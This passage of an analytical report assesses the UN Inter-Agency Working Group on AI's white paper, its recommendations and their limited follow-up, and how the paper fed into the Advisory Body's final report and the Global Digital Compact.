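The white paper draws its main lesson about companies from WHO's work on AI for health. Companies gave technical advice through advisory boards, a group of experts filtered it, and member states made the final decision without companies voting. This was meant to prevent conflicts of interest and regulatory capture, where an industry gains control over its regulator. Fournier-Tombs and colleagues defended the same separation, arguing that governments, unlike companies, are accountable to their citizens.

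The separation is a good safeguard because it keeps companies from voting on the rules, but it doesn't give governments the expertise to judge the companies' advice. Chesterman also points out that a small number of companies decide what to build, how quickly, with what safeguards and when to release it. The working group noted that companies report on AI safety only voluntarily and without standard metrics. It suggested considering standard disclosures, with lighter requirements for small firms. These disclosures would at least let governments compare what companies tell them.

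### New bodies or existing ones?

The argument for the networked approach is that AI raises different problems in hospitals, cockpits and hiring offices, and existing agencies already know these settings. They also have staff, members and legal mandates, so they can begin without years of negotiation. Research on institutions partly supports this. According to *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026), Cihon and colleagues found in 2020 that fragmented governance has drawbacks but also benefits, because competing forums can experiment and adapt. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) also describes several proposals that combine functions from different institutions instead of copying one.

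But a network needs its members to do different things. The same paper on WAICO cites a 2025 analysis of more than a hundred institutions involved in AI, which found that they were concentrated in Europe and that their functions differed little. Giving tasks to more agencies could easily increase this overlap.

Supporters of a new body can point out that no UN agency has a mandate to inspect the training of advanced AI models, and that better coordination among existing agencies will not create one. Belfield's proposed agency would set safeguards, monitor compliance and share the benefits of AI, and could grow gradually out of cooperation between national AI safety institutes. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) reports a faster proposal by Robinson, under which the United States and China would begin negotiations immediately to establish an initial International AI Agency by 2028.

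The obstacle is a lack of political will. Chesterman writes that at the 2024 Summit of the Future there was "no appetite and even less money" for anything ambitious. He argues that major changes in global institutions usually follow a crisis, as the UN followed the Second World War, though he counts the Montreal Protocol as a case of swift action.

The United States took a third position in April 2024, in a confidential paper it sent to other governments. According to *Biden administration douses UN's AI governance aspirations* (Lynch, 2024), the United States called new UN mechanisms "premature" without a clearer understanding of what existing agencies could not do. It preferred to strengthen those agencies. For example, the Food and Agriculture Organization could look at AI for food security, and the World Meteorological Organization at AI for forecasting. This order is reasonable, since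 governments that create an agency before they know its purpose may only duplicate an existing one. But waiting for consensus on the gaps also suited the United States, which had the most leading AI companies, because any large state could prolong the wait by disagreeing.

The United States and the working group had similar positions on new agencies but disagreed about the UN's importance. The group wanted the UN system to use its convening power and experience for global AI governance. The United States did not accept that the UN should be at the centre of this work, while a Chinese diplomat called the UN the "main channel".

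Diplomats told Lynch of a turf war inside the UN between the Secretary-General's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, who wanted a central role for the UN in governing AI, and agencies such as ITU and UNESCO, which argued that they were already doing what he proposed. ITU and UNESCO led the working group. Their preference for existing institutions may well be right for AI in medicine, aviation or employment, where those institutions have relevant expertise. It deserves more scepticism for the most advanced general-purpose models, because none of the institutions the group studied has inspected one.

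## What did it recommend, and what came of it?

The working group made six general recommendations on how the world should govern AI and nine specific ones for UN organisations. The clearest results are an online catalogue of the UN's AI projects and a model policy on how UN organisations use AI, although work on the policy began before the group recommended it. The Advisory Body also drew on the white paper's list of instruments, but as evidence that the UN's work on AI lacked coordination.

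### The general recommendations

The group addressed these to both the UN system and the Advisory Body:

1. Base AI governance on international law, including the UN Charter and human rights law, and on UN guidance for each sector.
2. Use what the UN already has, such as its convening power, instruments and expertise.
3. Match incentives and guard rails to the characteristics of each AI system and its use.
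4. Deliver governance through an "ecosystem" of functions such as research, standard-setting and monitoring.
5. Build on current UN initiatives, bearing in mind how slowly treaties develop and that some problems need a regional or sectoral approach.
6. Link AI governance to data governance, because AI depends on good data.

The group's main argument, in the second and fifth recommendations, is to start from existing institutions. The others are hard to disagree with and leave most of the details for others to work out. The third, for example, does not help a government decide whether recruitment software needs an independent audit or only a public disclosure. In support of the fourth, the group wrote that the entities in its survey had already tested these functions, but they had done so mostly on subjects such as aircraft, vaccines and labour standards.

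### The specific recommendations and their follow-up

The nine specific recommendations are for UN organisations only. None has a deadline, a budget or a lead agency, which makes it hard to hold anyone to them. The table compares them with what the Programmes Committee recorded in its reports of October 2024 and October 2025. Individual agencies may have done more.

| Recommendation | Follow-up |
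|---|---|
| Present the UN's AI tools and instruments as one toolbox | AI Resource Hub, about to launch in October 2025 |
| Expand taxonomies that guide governments through existing instruments | In the group's 2024 plan, but no result on record |
| Adopt or update internal policies on AI | Management Committee's framework for a model policy |
| Link and expand AI observatories | Partly covered by the Resource Hub |
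| Use existing expert networks to build consensus and share news of AI milestones | No result on record; governments created a new scientific panel |
| Build AI expertise inside UN organisations | Offer of training for UN staff |
| Provide sandboxes for testing ways to assess AI risks | Support from committee members, but no result on record |
| Manage risks proactively and expand foresight | In the group's 2024 plan, but no result on record |
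| Invest in talent, data, computing power and regulators' skills | A priority for committee members, but no new fund on record |

The white paper stressed the speed of AI, but it took about a year to agree on a plan for acting on the paper. In March 2024 the Programmes Committee asked the group for a proposal on better coordination that took the white paper's recommendations into account. The group presented a 12-month plan in Madrid that October, according to the UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination's *Report of the High-level Committee on Programmes at its forty-eighth session* (2024). Most members liked the toolbox, taxonomies and sandboxes but wanted more detail. They told the group to choose a few activities that it could finish in a year, and to leave operational work and dealings with governments to other forums. The committee extended the group for 12 months but sent the plan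 back, and approved a revised version in March 2025.

The main product was the AI Resource Hub. The UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination's *Report of the High-level Committee on Programmes at its fiftieth session* (2025) describes it as a searchable platform with more than 700 AI initiatives from over 50 UN entities. A health ministry official could presumably use it to see which agencies already work on AI for diagnosis and avoid funding a duplicate project.

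The hub only partly meets the recommendation, because it lists projects and the group had recommended a toolbox of rules. The group wanted governments to see all the relevant instruments in one place, so that they could adopt them and monitor the results. It also suggested that the UN's observatories, the websites that collect AI policies and examples, add a full list of applicable UN laws and show how countries had put them into practice. Neither feature appears in the committee's report. The hub seems closer to the UN's existing annual report on its AI activities, which listed nearly 300 projects in 2022.

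The toolbox recommendation also called for building on the "more impactful initiatives". But the group had not assessed the quality of the instruments, so anyone following it would first have to find out which ones worked.

The model policy matches the recommendation more closely, but the white paper deserves little credit for it. The two committees had commissioned the policy work alongside the white paper, and the recommendation explicitly builds on that work, so the framework would almost certainly exist even if the group had made no recommendations.

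The group reasoned that an agency with strong technical staff can become a trusted authority whose guidance others treat as a norm. It acknowledged that the UN competes with the AI industry for technical staff and left incentives for further discussion. In October 2025, ITU and UNESCO offered to help train UN staff, which is worthwhile but does not solve the hiring problem.

The sandboxes were meant to let governments and others meet on a UN platform to develop and test methods of assessing AI risks. The group noted that a few countries had just set up AI safety institutes to do similar work. The World Food Programme was building a sandbox at the time, but its purpose was to try out AI solutions with shared data and computing power.

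The recommendation on foresight is perhaps the most disappointing. Only 34 per cent of UN entities had a foresight strategy in September 2023, mostly for climate and crises. In this recommendation, the group also called for deliberations on "whether" the UN system could play a role in addressing existential risks from AI. The committee discussed AI in October 2024 and October 2025, but neither report records any such deliberation.

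### The exchange with the Advisory Body

Information passed in both directions. In December 2023 the technology envoy's office passed the group's preliminary findings to the Advisory Body's co-chairs. The same month, the Advisory Body published an interim report with five guiding principles and seven functions that international AI governance might need. The working group cited the report and took the seven functions into account when it chose its own four. It did not publish a mapping, but by content they match fairly well:

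- **Scientific consensus** covers regular assessment of where AI is heading.
- **Norm-setting** covers making governance efforts compatible and grounding them in international norms, and harmonising standards and frameworks for safety and risk.
- **Monitoring and enforcement** covers monitoring risks, reporting incidents and coordinating emergency response, and ensuring compliance and accountability.
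- **Development** covers using AI for economic and social benefit, and cooperating on talent, computing power, data and open-source models.

Emergency response is the worst fit. The group discussed it elsewhere, in its lessons on agility, using examples such as how the UN refugee agency mobilises emergency funds.

Merging the Advisory Body's seven functions into four also lost some information. The Advisory Body had ranked its functions by institutional "hardness", from horizon scanning, which requires little authority, to enforcing compliance, which requires a lot. People it consulted pointed out that the harder functions would need treaty obligations first, and that nobody had yet made the case for institutions to carry them out. The white paper doesn't rank its four functions, so a reader could easily miss that enforcing rules would require much more agreement among governments than producing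 a scientific report.

Philip Thigo, a member of the Advisory Body, joined the Programmes Committee's March 2024 session remotely. According to the UN Chief Executives Board, he said that the Advisory Body was especially interested in finance because many governments had little money for data, computing power and talent. Committee members suggested that the Advisory Body draw on the white paper. Thigo replied that AI governance would have to be multilayered and networked, and he saw a role for the UN system particularly in sector-specific uses. His view was close to the working group's, but the interim report had already called for a networked approach, so the similarity does not show that the white paper persuaded him. The committee then told its secretariat to submit the white paper to the Advisory Body once it was final.

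### What the Advisory Body did with the white paper

The Advisory Body, which has 39 members from 33 countries (United Nations, *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*), released its final report on 19 September 2024 (United Nations, *UN Secretary-General’s High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence Releases Proposals*, 2024).

The final report of the UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), cites the white paper at least twice, in a footnote and as the source of a figure. The figure shows 27 instruments that may apply to AI, 23 of which are binding, and the accompanying text mentions another 29 documents specifically on AI, none of which are binding. This agrees with the most important result in the white paper's annex, that no UN instrument is both binding and about AI.

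The Advisory Body's totals differ from the 72 rows in the official version because it used a draft dated 28 February 2024, about two weeks before the Programmes Committee considered the paper. The figure also has no binding mark next to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which binds the states that have joined it, so the number of binding instruments in the figure is higher than 23.

The working group called the inventory a strong foundation. The Advisory Body concluded from the same inventory that the UN's responses had developed ad hoc, without an overall strategy, and that this invited overlap. It also said that no UN entity deals with AI governance comprehensively, because each has a specific mandate and works with a specific ministry, such as the labour ministry for the International Labour Organization. It still thought these efforts could be an efficient way to govern AI in particular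 sectors, with "proper orchestration". The Advisory Body's reading is probably more useful, because a long list of instruments shows that agencies are active, but a government still has to work out which ones to use and whether they are consistent.

In October 2024 the working group's leaders told the Programmes Committee that the group's work had been crucial in shaping the Advisory Body's discussions. Gabriela Ramos of UNESCO also said that the final report's references to existing UN instruments drew on the white paper. Ramos was right about the references, as the figure shows, but the broader claim is harder to support. Both groups wanted to base AI governance on the UN Charter and human rights and to link it to data governance, but these were already principles in the Advisory Body's interim report. Global Partners Digital's *The Final Report of HLAB-AI* (2024) found that the principles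 stayed the same in the final report.

The recommendations differ more than the principles:

| Advisory Body's recommendation | Closest idea in the white paper |
|---|---|
| Independent scientific panel with an annual report | Strengthen existing UN networks |
| Policy dialogue twice a year | Use the UN's convening power |
| Exchange to register AI standards and find gaps | Toolbox and taxonomies |
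| Network of centres to develop AI skills | Invest in talent and regulators' skills |
| Global fund for AI | Invest in data and computing power |
| Global framework for AI training data | Link AI governance to data governance |
| Small AI office under the Secretary-General | Coordinate through existing mechanisms |

In most rows, the Advisory Body proposed creating something new, while the working group would have extended what already existed. The best example is the AI office, which the Advisory Body wanted to act as the "glue" between its other proposals and help the UN take a common position. Some of its staff would be on loan from agencies such as ITU and UNESCO. Much of this resembles what the working group already did, but the office would report to the Secretary-General rather than to a committee of agencies.

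The white paper named the need that the fund addresses but did not estimate its cost. The UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence put the need at $350 million to $1 billion a year, including in-kind contributions from companies. Members of the Programmes Committee later suggested exploring a programme with the UN's Joint Sustainable Development Goals (SDG) Fund. According to the Advisory Body, the Joint SDG Fund's digital transformation stream had financed one project, worth $250,000. This is less than 0.1 per cent of the lower estimate.

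The Advisory Body and the working group were closest on an international AI agency. The Advisory Body considered recommending one but decided against it "currently", citing the difficulty of building large institutions. It wrote, however, that governing AI might eventually require more authority and resources, for functions such as verification and enforcement, if the risks became more acute. It was therefore more open to a future agency than the working group, which favored continuing the networked approach.

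### From the Global Digital Compact to the Scientific Panel

Governments adopted the Global Digital Compact on 22 September 2024, according to *Governing AI for Humanity*, a set of draft slides from the UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence. The body's interim report had been public for nine months, but governments received the final report, which has the same title as the slides, only three days before the adoption, so it can have had little effect on the compact's text. In the compact, governments committed to creating a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI. They also proposed an office to coordinate digital matters across the UN system.

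The General Assembly settled the details in August 2025 with resolution 79/325. It provided for a panel of 40 experts and an annual dialogue, with meetings scheduled for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. The Advisory Body had wanted two meetings a year.

The resolution also asks the Secretary-General to arrange support for the panel and the dialogue "within existing resources and mandates", drawing on capacities across the UN system, including those of the working group, which it mentions by name. This shows that governments knew of the group and expected to use it, but not that they relied on the white paper. With no new money, the panel and the dialogue depend on staff whom UN organisations already employ, which makes coordination between those organisations more important.

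A few weeks later, in October 2025, the Programmes Committee ended the group's mandate for procedural reasons. The committee's subsidiary bodies are temporary and exist for internal coordination, and its chair had already ruled out another extension. Members still wanted system-wide coordination on AI and strongly supported turning the group into an independent mechanism outside the committee.

ITU's *UN Inter-Agency Working Group on AI* describes the same change more positively: the group became a "stable institutional coordination mechanism", with ITU and UNESCO as its secretariat and more than 50 UN entities as members. The two accounts are compatible, since the committee ended only its own supervision of the group. But the committee had requested and reviewed the follow-up to the white paper, and it is unclear who would now ask what happened to the taxonomies or the sandboxes.
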